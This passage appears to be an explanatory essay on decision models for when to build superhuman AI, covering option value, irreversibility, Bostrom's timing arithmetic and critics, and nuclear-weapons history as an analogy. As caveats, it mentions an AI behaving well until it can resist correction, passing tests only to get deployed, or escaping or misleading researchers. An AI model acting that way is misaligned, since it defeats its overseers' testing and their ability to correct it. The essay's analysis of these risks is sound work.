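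The prospect of better information does not always lead people to keep more options open, as choices about saving show. In Epstein's example, a person divides their wealth between three periods and expects news about the return on savings before the second. Spending is irreversible, because nobody can save money they have already spent. Expecting more informative news gives the person a reason to save more, so that they have more to invest when it arrives. But it also improves their prospects whatever they save, which lets them spend more now. If α, a measure of their aversion to risk, is below 1, they save more; if it is above 1, they save less; and if it is exactly 1, the prospect of better information makes no difference. Similarly, a company that must order machinery before it knows the price of its product may order more or less when it expects better information.

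*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

Epstein's exceptions don't matter if building superhuman AI is a single yes-or-no decision. But something like them could arise on the gradual path that Ord describes, where companies decide every year how far to go. People who expect safety researchers to understand the systems much better in two years might reasonably accept more risk today.

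### Starting slowly

The best-known application to AI, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, a disaster will occur at an unknown date and cause damage in every sector using the technology, and some of those sectors will then be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

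A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds μ × λ × η × L. Here μ is the current probability that the flaw exists, λ is the rate at which the disaster would then arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and L is the long-run loss from being stuck. If every sector could always switch back, η would be 0, and so would the threshold. The model would then give no reason for caution, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it is more productive than the old one.

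Adoption should start slowly because people learn as time passes without a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, people begin with a 20% belief in the flaw and, if it exists, expect a disaster to take 20 years on average. By Bayes' rule, their belief falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. The sectors that would suffer least from a disaster switch first. Adoption then speeds up because, when belief in the flaw is small, each further fall makes the risk acceptable in many more sectors. The illustration assumes that half of the sectors can't switch back and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year.

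If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. It seems backwards that faster growth should justify slower adoption, but one reason is that the damage also grows faster. Another is that when future gains are very large, a short delay takes away only a small share of them. Faster growth does justify faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

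These dates shouldn't be read as advice about superhuman AI. Acemoglu and Lensman chose round numbers and ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. The disaster they model is also much milder than extinction, since half of the economy recovers from it. And they treat every year without a disaster as evidence of safety. That would be a mistake with an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction, because its good behaviour would be weak evidence that it was safe.

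### Learning that comes only from building

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that how fast people learn doesn't depend on how much they use the technology. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and they accept that the usual conclusions don't apply if people can learn only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill a well to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but a biologist can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anybody cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann think most environmental decisions are like the forest case. Wiblin's doubt about a halt in 2023 suggests that some learning about AI is more like drilling.

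Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes this assumption and gets a very different answer. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts AI. If adoption is reversible, a government that is optimistic about AI should adopt it everywhere at once. Even a moderately pessimistic government should do so, accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether AI is harmful. If adoption is irreversible, the motive for caution returns, and partial adoption is often best.

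Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a government can observe and then limit. His reasoning doesn't apply to a catastrophe that people would discover only by suffering it, but it does apply to weaker systems if what people learn from them is also true of stronger ones.

Suppose, in the worked example, that people learn nothing by waiting but can build at a tenth of full scale, with a tenth of the gains and losses at stake, and learn for certain from that whether the AI is safe. The trial is worth 5. Building the other nine-tenths a period later, only if the AI is safe, is worth another 72.9. The total is 77.9, compared with 50 for building everything now and 45 for waiting idly. A small trial is therefore the best policy if one is possible. The dispute is over whether anyone can put only a tenth of the stakes at risk with superhuman AI, or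 whether researchers can learn enough from systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a company can scale a technology up but never back down, and it cares too little about harm to others. The regulator knows at most as much as the company does. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from a speed limit, which caps the technology's scale and adjusts that cap as evidence arrives. The company can still go more slowly if it privately learns something worrying. Under some further conditions, the speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway.

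This supports limiting the pace more directly than stopping completely, though the best limit might be zero for a while. The regulator also has to work out what path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and much of the disagreement is about that path.

### Sunk costs on both sides

Restraint also causes losses that nobody can recover. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. Pollution may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early. But a power company that installs equipment to clean its emissions can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait before requiring the equipment.

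In one version of Pindyck's model, uncertainty about future damage makes it best to regulate later. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should act once the damage reaches a certain level. Uncertainty multiplies that level by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. At γ = 2, for example, the damage would have to be twice as large before the government should act. Pindyck also reports Charles Kolstad's finding that when both kinds of irreversibility are present, uncertainty may justify either more or less pollution at the start. Sims writes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that the sunk costs of policy often have the larger effect.

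Opponents of restraint could use this to argue that governments should wait for better evidence before imposing a moratorium, because a moratorium would have sunk costs, such as the money spent on an inspection agency and the careers of researchers who leave the field. In the worked example, an unrecoverable cost of more than 31 would cancel the benefit of waiting even with perfect learning.

But the argument for delaying pollution controls may not apply to AI. Regulating emissions a year late adds a year of pollution, whereas if a government waits a year too long to restrict superhuman AI, somebody may already have taken the irreversible step. Restraint does have sunk costs, but they probably count for more against a moratorium lasting decades than against a short one.

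### Losses without limit

The worked example gives a bad outcome a value of −400, but many people would say that extinction is incomparably worse. If the loss were 1,000,000, people should build only once the chance of it fell below about 1 in 10,000. Ord doubts that anyone could measure even a 1% chance of such an event by experiment, so the wait could be very long. If the loss were infinite, any chance above zero would rule out building, however much people had learned.

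Infinite values also undermine the case for waiting. If a good future is infinitely valuable, failing to reach it is an infinite loss. Waiting might lead to that loss too, by leaving humanity exposed to some other catastrophe that superhuman AI would have prevented. Building and waiting then both risk an infinite loss, and comparing them doesn't show which is better.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people discount the future faster than the new technology grows, which keeps the values in their model finite. As the two rates approach each other, the benefits of the technology and the damage from a disaster both become enormous, and the best level of adoption falls to zero. People should then wait, because they would lose almost none of the potential gains by delaying, while a disaster could destroy nearly all of them. The result depends on how people value very large gains and losses. Acemoglu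 and Lensman cite work by Charles Jones, who found that the decision to use a potentially lethal AI depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and whether there is a limit to how much they can benefit from consuming more.

It makes more sense to treat extinction as a very large but finite loss and see how the decision changes with the size of that loss. In the worked example, a larger loss always strengthens the case against building now. It also raises the standard of evidence needed to stop waiting, so people who stress the size of the loss need to say what evidence would satisfy them.

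### The precautionary principle

Critics often treat the argument for restraint as a case of the precautionary principle, which Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) trace to international treaties from the mid-1980s onwards. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective protection. The declaration doesn't specify how much protection they should provide.

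Strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid an activity until somebody shows that it is safe. Suppose that waiting exposes nine in ten unsafe systems in the worked example. If people find no problem, the chance that the system is unsafe is still about 1.1%. By option-value reasoning they should build it, and the whole plan is worth 77.4. The strong principle would still forbid building, because nobody has ruled out the bad outcome. The two also disagree when nobody expects to learn anything by waiting. Option value is then zero, so it gives no reason to wait, but the strong principle still forbids building.

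The standard objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which Sunstein has made for years, is that they forbid every option. Superhuman AI might kill people, but so might going without the medicines it would discover. Nobody can prove that either choice is safe, so a government that applied the principle consistently could neither build it nor refrain from building it.

Defenders can reply by limiting the principle to catastrophes from which humanity could never recover, and by applying it to both options. Deaths from disease during a delay would then not count, because humanity would survive them and could still build later. This reply answers the charge as long as waiting carries a much smaller risk of permanent catastrophe than building does. But establishing that requires estimating and comparing the two risks, so defenders can no longer use the principle to avoid that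 calculation.

The public demands for restraint fall between these positions. The open letter of March 2023 asked for safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that tolerates some remaining risk. The Statement on Superintelligence is less clear about what its scientific consensus on safety would require. The demand is compatible with option value if scientists need only agree that the benefits justify the remaining risk, but it is a strong precautionary principle if they must rule out catastrophe altogether.

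## Models that count the cost of delay in lives

The worked example assumed, for illustration, that each period of delay loses 10% of whatever superhuman AI would be worth. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead measures the loss in deaths, counting the people who would have lived if superhuman AI had come sooner and cured disease and ageing. His working paper makes the strongest quantitative case against a long delay. It surprised some readers because his earlier papers did much to persuade people that humanity's long-term survival should come first.

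In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is bad for the eight billion people it would kill, but the loss of people who might have lived later doesn't make it worse. In a note above the online version, he warns that this approach leaves out other important factors, which people would have to consider before deciding which timeline is best "all things considered".

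Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease. The patient may die in surgery, but without it the disease will kill them, probably within months. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which some writers use, because humanity isn't safe while it waits either. About 170,000 people die every day.

### Now or never

In the simplest model, people either launch superintelligence today or never build it. Without it, Bostrom gives the average living person another 40 years, since global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone,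 launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. At exactly 97%, people would have a 3% chance of 1,400 more years, for an average of 42.

The threshold depends heavily on how much life superintelligence would add. If it added only 20 years, launching would raise life expectancy only when the risk was below 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67%.

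When a commenter said the model implies that a 97% risk is acceptable, Bostrom replied that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading. The model shows only that average life expectancy would go up. It also compares launching with never launching, whereas most supporters of restraint, including Ord, want to keep the option of building later.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let p₀ be the chance of catastrophe if people launch today, and suppose that safety work makes it fall at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Expected remaining life is then

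E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Bostrom finds that E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or at once if this is negative.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best delay is then only eight months, and people would launch with about a 19% chance of killing everyone. At that point, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. The deaths during that year would roughly cancel this gain, because 2.5% of people would die and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have lived to enjoy a successful launch.

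If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay in this model is 9.4 years, and people would launch with the risk still at 19%. A higher starting risk makes people wait longer but doesn't lower the risk they accept at launch. They accept less only if safety research is faster. If research halved the risk every year, they would launch when it had fallen to about 3%.

Bostrom then adds three complications:

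- People may care less about benefits that come later, so he discounts the future by 3% a year. This makes the distant centuries of extra life count for less, and people wait longer.
- Life after a successful launch may be twice as good as life now. People then have more to gain from reaching it soon, and they wait less.
- Extra years may matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Allowing for this makes people more cautious.

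The table gives the best delays as he adds each complication to the ones before it, assuming safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Model | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
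| With diminishing returns | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Bostrom concludes that the best delays are usually modest, and that these complications don't overturn the basic result. That is fair if safety research is fast. When the risk starts at 50% and research halves it every year, all four versions recommend waiting between three and four years. When research removes only 1% of the risk a year, two versions recommend launching at once, one recommends waiting 4.4 years and one recommends waiting 29 years. The recommended delay therefore depends heavily on the pace of safety research, and nobody knows what that pace will be.

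### Ord's 80 million expected deaths

Ord and Bostrom use similar arithmetic, although Ord's figure of 80 million expected deaths from a 1% chance of extinction, which also appears in the summary of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, seems to support the opposite conclusion. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, so one percentage point of extinction risk equals roughly 15 months of deaths. Even if superintelligence would have prevented every death during a year's delay, the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

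Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, but the 62 million deaths each year are only about 0.8% of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but places too many deaths in the early years, since most people alive today will die decades from now. If the death rate in the formula is 0.8% and everything else stays the same, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about 11 years, by which time the risk is about 6%. The best delay is probably somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

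### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom's advice depends on when a delay happens, and he divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody can yet build the system, so safety researchers have to study weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but its developers haven't fully deployed it, so they can test it in controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

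Bostrom assumes that safety work would cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the second phase and 25% a year for the next year. The rate would then fall to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% after that. In one scenario, the system is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. Under these assumptions, developers should pause for 1.3 years before deployment. If they could also choose when to reach the second phase, they should go straight to it and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

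The model's optimal pauses closely follow the phases he assumed. Across his eight scenarios and seven levels of risk, a pause is optimal in 44 cases. In 32 of them, the pause ends after exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, when the assumed rate of progress drops. If the windfall were small, or took five years to arrive, the optimal pause would be different. The windfall also depends on researchers being able to study a nearly superhuman system without it escaping or misleading them.

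In a further version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, but they run tests as they make it safer. Bostrom finds that they do better by launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing than by fixing a date in advance. The benefit of being able to adjust the date is an example of option value. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. Bostrom assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, which is optimistic if a system can behave well just to get deployed.

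### Future generations

The most common objection is that Bostrom leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that Bostrom's reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble humanity's survival on any slim hope of immortality. Haggstrom, a mathematician who has long written about AI risk, makes a related complaint in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper argues for speed while leaving Bostrom free to say he was only exploring one moral view.

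Bostrom answers that the person-affecting view could be one part of a more plausible view, like a caucus in a parliament, though he wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth. He also thinks governments act more as if they serve their living citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever exist. For example, they spend much more on current services than on preventing climate change, and they leave debts for later generations to pay. His critics reply that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any will exist.

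Even a little concern for future generations makes the best delay much longer. One commenter reran the basic timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for their sake. With a 20% risk of extinction that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Those people would still expect to live for about 1,000 years, and the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%.

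Giving full weight to future people, as the impersonal view does, could justify much longer delays if they lower existential risk. Bostrom notes that he reached this conclusion in his 2003 paper on the losses from delayed technology.

### Whose risk it is

A heart patient can refuse surgery, and nobody else dies if the operation fails, whereas a few people could make the choice about superintelligence for everybody. Haggstrom therefore wants the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, much as Ord does, and finds it shocking that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He also doubts that most people have the preferences assumed in the model. He expects that people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000.

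Bostrom replied to a similar objection in the comments. He agrees that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but says somebody can still work out the consequences to inform it. The same analysis can be useful whoever ought to decide about AI. He also expects the actual decision to come from a process that falls short of full legitimacy, so he is more interested in how various people might influence it.

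That reply defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone the right to act on the result. People would disagree about the best date even if they accepted every number in the model. Bostrom recognises that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, while healthy young people can wait. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour speed. But an average across the population can't show that a healthy 20-year-old should accept a risk taken mainly for somebody else's benefit.

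Another commenter pressed this point by imagining a bargain that gives 3% of people 1,400 more years by killing the other 97%. Under the now-or-never formula, this is exactly as good as Bostrom's gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone, though most people would find the bargain monstrous. For anyone who cares about the future, the gamble is worse, because the 3% who survive the bargain could have children. Bostrom replied that there may be a moral difference between going out to kill people and allowing technology to advance, and that the bargain would also produce very unequal outcomes. Both points are reasonable, but they imply that life expectancy alone can't settle the matter.

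### Other outcomes and other cures

The basic model has only two outcomes after launch: people live for a very long time or they all die. One commenter pointed out that a superintelligence might instead leave many people in permanent servitude, perhaps to whoever controlled it. If that would be worse than death, the tolerable risk is lower. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everybody, which would raise the tolerable chance of misalignment. Another commenter doubted that everyone would get the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires did, average life expectancy would barely change.

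Superintelligence may also not be the only way to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would reduce the harm of waiting. In one scenario, where the system is ready now and has an 80% risk, the best pause is 6.3 years. If the death rate fell immediately to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would rise to 18 years, or 34 with a lower discount rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a treatment is. One commenter found this omission strange in a paper so careful about other uncertainties.

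Others suggested cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing technology already preserves people well enough, but almost nobody uses it. He says longevity research has been slow, although AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to pause as late as possible. It is also a reason to expect that the world could keep many of AI's medical benefits under a moratorium on superintelligence.

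### Whether anyone could pause late

Bostrom's advice assumes that developers who have raced to get close to superhuman AI will then be able to stop. He says the leading company is only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead before the pause ended. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, perhaps with inspectors to check that their biggest data centres were idle. But such an agreement could take years to prepare, and moving as fast as possible would leave less time for that.

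Bostrom also lists many ways in which pausing could backfire. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again. One that exempted national security could push the work into military programmes, with less public oversight. Developers might also keep putting off the launch. One commenter objected that most of the list describes badly designed pauses. That is true, but a well-designed pause would still be hard to get, including the brief one that Bostrom recommends.

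### Protection from other dangers

A 2021 model by Binder, summarised by Bostrom, considers humanity's survival instead of individual lives. It compares the one-off risk of deploying superintelligence with the risk that builds up each year from everything else, such as war and engineered disease. Superintelligence might protect people from those other dangers, so waiting also puts humanity's survival at risk. Under this model, waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work improves the odds of a successful launch by more than that year's risk from other sources.

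If the launch risk falls by a fraction r each year and the background risk is b a year, the best time to launch is when the launch risk reaches b/(b + r). Ord's 2020 estimates imply a background risk, excluding AI, of about 7% a century, or 0.07% a year. If safety work removes a tenth of the launch risk each year, the best time to launch is when that risk falls below 0.7%. Starting from 20%, that would take about 32 years.

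A background risk of 1% a year would cut the wait to about eight years, but it would also mean a 63% chance of permanent catastrophe within a century, far above Ord's estimate. The result also depends on which disasters count as background risk. One commenter guessed that nuclear war and similar dangers come to perhaps 1% a year, but thought humanity would eventually recover from them. Bostrom replied to another commenter that such disasters still matter greatly on the person-affecting view, because they would kill people alive now. Someone who cares mainly about permanent loss would leave out most of that risk, and so could accept a wait of decades.

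## The historical record: what could and could not be undone about nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons offer more than eighty years of evidence about what people can undo after building something dangerous. Governments have dismantled most of the warheads they ever made, and South Africa gave up its whole arsenal, but nobody has found a way to erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

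In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard realised that a neutron hitting an atom might release two more neutrons, which could each hit another atom, and so on. Such a chain reaction could release enormous amounts of energy. Szilard patented the idea, and in 1936 he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. It stayed secret, partly because hardly anyone else took the idea seriously.

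Secrecy became much harder after December 1938, when chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Physicists in several countries began checking whether fission released spare neutrons. Early in 1939 Szilard asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish their results. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie refused. After his team published, the Americans did too. That April, German scientists told their government that a nuclear explosive might be possible.

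American physicists had more success when they agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers. Fermi had found that pure graphite would work in a reactor, and he kept this to himself. German physicists tested graphite that was too impure, wrongly concluded that it would not work, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

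Szilard wanted to keep the bomb from Germany, not to prevent it altogether, and in 1939 he drafted the letter, signed by Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about it. He probably delayed Germany somewhat, but in 1939 a single refusal was enough to defeat his efforts.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might burn the world by igniting nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. At a high enough temperature, nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If a pocket of hot air produced energy faster than it lost it, the reaction could spread. Teller took the problem to several colleagues, including Hans Bethe, the head of the Manhattan Project's theoretical division. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes Bethe's recollections.

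Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in 1946, a year after the first explosions, so the decision to go ahead must have relied on earlier versions. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that the nuclei reacted whenever they came into contact and that each reaction released as much energy as it plausibly could. They compared this energy with what hot electrons would radiate away and found that the losses were always greater than the gains, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports.

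The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at around 100 billion degrees the energy losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a fission bomb would have had to split more than a thousand tonnes of material to heat enough air to that temperature, and the Nagasaki bomb split about one kilogram. In a larger fireball, light bouncing off the hot electrons would carry away still more energy. Even so, the three physicists concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

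Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In 1959, 14 years after the war, the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, that would have meant accepting about 7,000 expected deaths. This famous figure rests on Buck's article, and Bethe rejected it, saying that ignition was impossible and not a matter of probabilities. The 1946 report gives no probability, so it would be unwise to treat three in a million as a standard that the Manhattan Project applied.

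### Castle Bravo

The designers of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in March 1954, expected 6 megatons and got 15. As Nielsen explains, they had expected the lithium-7 in the bomb to do nothing, but it produced tritium, which fuses easily and added to the explosion.

The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Nielsen reports that more than a thousand people suffered serious exposure. The number of deaths is disputed. Much of the damage proved hard to undo. Bikini's islanders, who had left in 1946 to make way for tests, began to return around 1970 but had to leave again in 1978 because the atoll was still too radioactive.

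The Bravo designers left out a reaction, a mistake that rechecking their arithmetic would not have revealed. The ignition calculation was better protected against this kind of mistake because it used a deliberately pessimistic limit, whereas the Bravo designers used their best estimate. But a pessimistic limit covers only the processes that somebody has thought of. Bravo was 2.5 times as powerful as predicted. An error that large in the energy released by nitrogen would have eliminated the smallest safety margin in the ignition report, though only at temperatures that no bomb could have produced.

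### The Baruch Plan and the spread of the bomb

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and in June 1946 it offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed that an international authority should own or control every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The authority would punish violators, and no member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment. Once these controls were working, the United States would hand over its bombs. It had about nine at the time.

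The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, in which countries would first ban and destroy the weapons and then agree on controls. Each side was asking the other to take the step that would be harder to reverse. If the United States had disarmed first, it would have lost its monopoly. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. That December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

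The Soviet Union had already obtained much of the secret of the atomic bomb by the end of the Second World War. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who joined the atomic espionage department just after the war and found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them classified American documents. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

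Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is fewer than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most countries have promised not to acquire the bomb, probably helped limit the number, as did American promises to defend allies. But a country can leave the treaty, as North Korea did in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

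### Fewer warheads, and fewer limits

The number of weapons has proved much easier to reduce than the number of countries that have them. The world's stockpile fell from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,200 at the start of 2025. About 9,600 of those were available for use, and the rest were waiting to be dismantled. Russia and the United States owned almost 90% of the total. Nielsen points out that the remaining stockpile is still enough to destroy every city with more than 100,000 people.

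Some of these cuts would be easier to reverse than others. A warhead that has been taken off a missile and stored can be put back. If technicians take the warhead apart, its plutonium core still lasts for thousands of years, and the United States keeps thousands of these cores in Texas. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold it to American power companies as fuel. These reductions were the most permanent, because uranium that has split in a reactor can't be used to make a bomb.

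New START, the treaty that limited Russia's and the United States' deployed nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, leaving the two largest arsenals without a treaty limit for the first time in decades. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. President Putin later proposed that both countries keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended, but President Trump said he would rather negotiate a new treaty. Both countries have hundreds of stored warheads they could put back on missiles and bombers. China, which New START never covered, had about 600 warheads by 2025 and was adding roughly 100 a year.

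### Countries that gave up their weapons

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. It had six bombs and part of a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in 1990. Workers took the bombs apart, melted down the uranium and destroyed the designs. De Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, and international inspectors then checked the production records against the material that remained. South Africa kept the uranium, under inspection, and would therefore not have to start from nothing if it decided to build bombs again. But it has shown no sign of wanting them, and the threats that led it to build them, such as Soviet-backed forces in Angola, have gone.

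Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited their weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, Kazakhstan about 1,400 and Belarus about 80, and all three also had shorter-range weapons. Moscow kept the launch codes, so none of the three could have fired these weapons right away, though Ukraine might eventually have gained control of its share. By the end of 1996 they had sent every warhead to Russia.

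Moving the weapons was only part of the work. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes how the United States paid to secure and dismantle much of the former Soviet arsenal. The United States also helped fund science centres in Moscow and Kyiv, so that weapons scientists could find other work and would be less tempted to sell their skills abroad.

Later events make this example less encouraging. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, and Ukraine had no way to get the warheads back. In 2023 Russia announced that it had moved nuclear weapons into Belarus, though it kept control of them. Giving up weapons can therefore be irreversible too, at least for a country that relies on promises made in return.

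### Cutting up the bombers

Countries can also destroy weapons in view of their rivals. Under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States eliminated about 365 B-52 bombers at an air base in the Arizona desert. A crane dropped a steel blade weighing about six tonnes onto each aircraft, cutting off the wings and tail and breaking up the body. Crews then left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that Russian satellites could photograph them.

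In Ord's version, a huge circular saw cuts the bombers in half, tractors pull the halves apart and spy planes fly over to look. He believes the halves are still lying on the runways. He is right about the main point, that both countries found a way to prove they had destroyed the aircraft. But in American accounts, a falling blade cut up the bombers in a storage yard, and satellites observed the results. Ord may be thinking of later work under New START, when crews used saws to cut the tails off other B-52s.

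The cutting made a practical difference. In 2015 the US Air Force returned a B-52 to service after about seven years in the same yard, which would have been impossible if the plane had been cut up. The United States could still build new bombers, but that takes many years and is hard to hide.

### Weapons that nobody has used since 1945

Fear of retaliation only partly explains why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, because several nuclear powers have also held back against opponents who could not retaliate in kind. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan. Political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a "nuclear taboo" developed over these decades, making leaders see the weapons as unacceptable as well as risky. Leaders may also have thought the weapons would be of little military use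 in such wars, so it is hard to measure how much the taboo contributed.

Luck has played a part too. Nielsen credits two Soviet officers with preventing nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Vasili Arkhipov reportedly refused to approve firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Nobody can know whether war would have followed if they had acted differently.

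The 81 years without nuclear war are weaker evidence of safety than they may seem. If the chance of war had been 3% every year, the chance of avoiding it for that long would have been only about 8%, so the yearly risk was probably below 3%. But if it had been 1%, the chance of avoiding war would have been 44%. The record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of 1%, which would make nuclear war more likely than not within a century. Restraint from using nuclear weapons also has to continue indefinitely, and a single use could end it.

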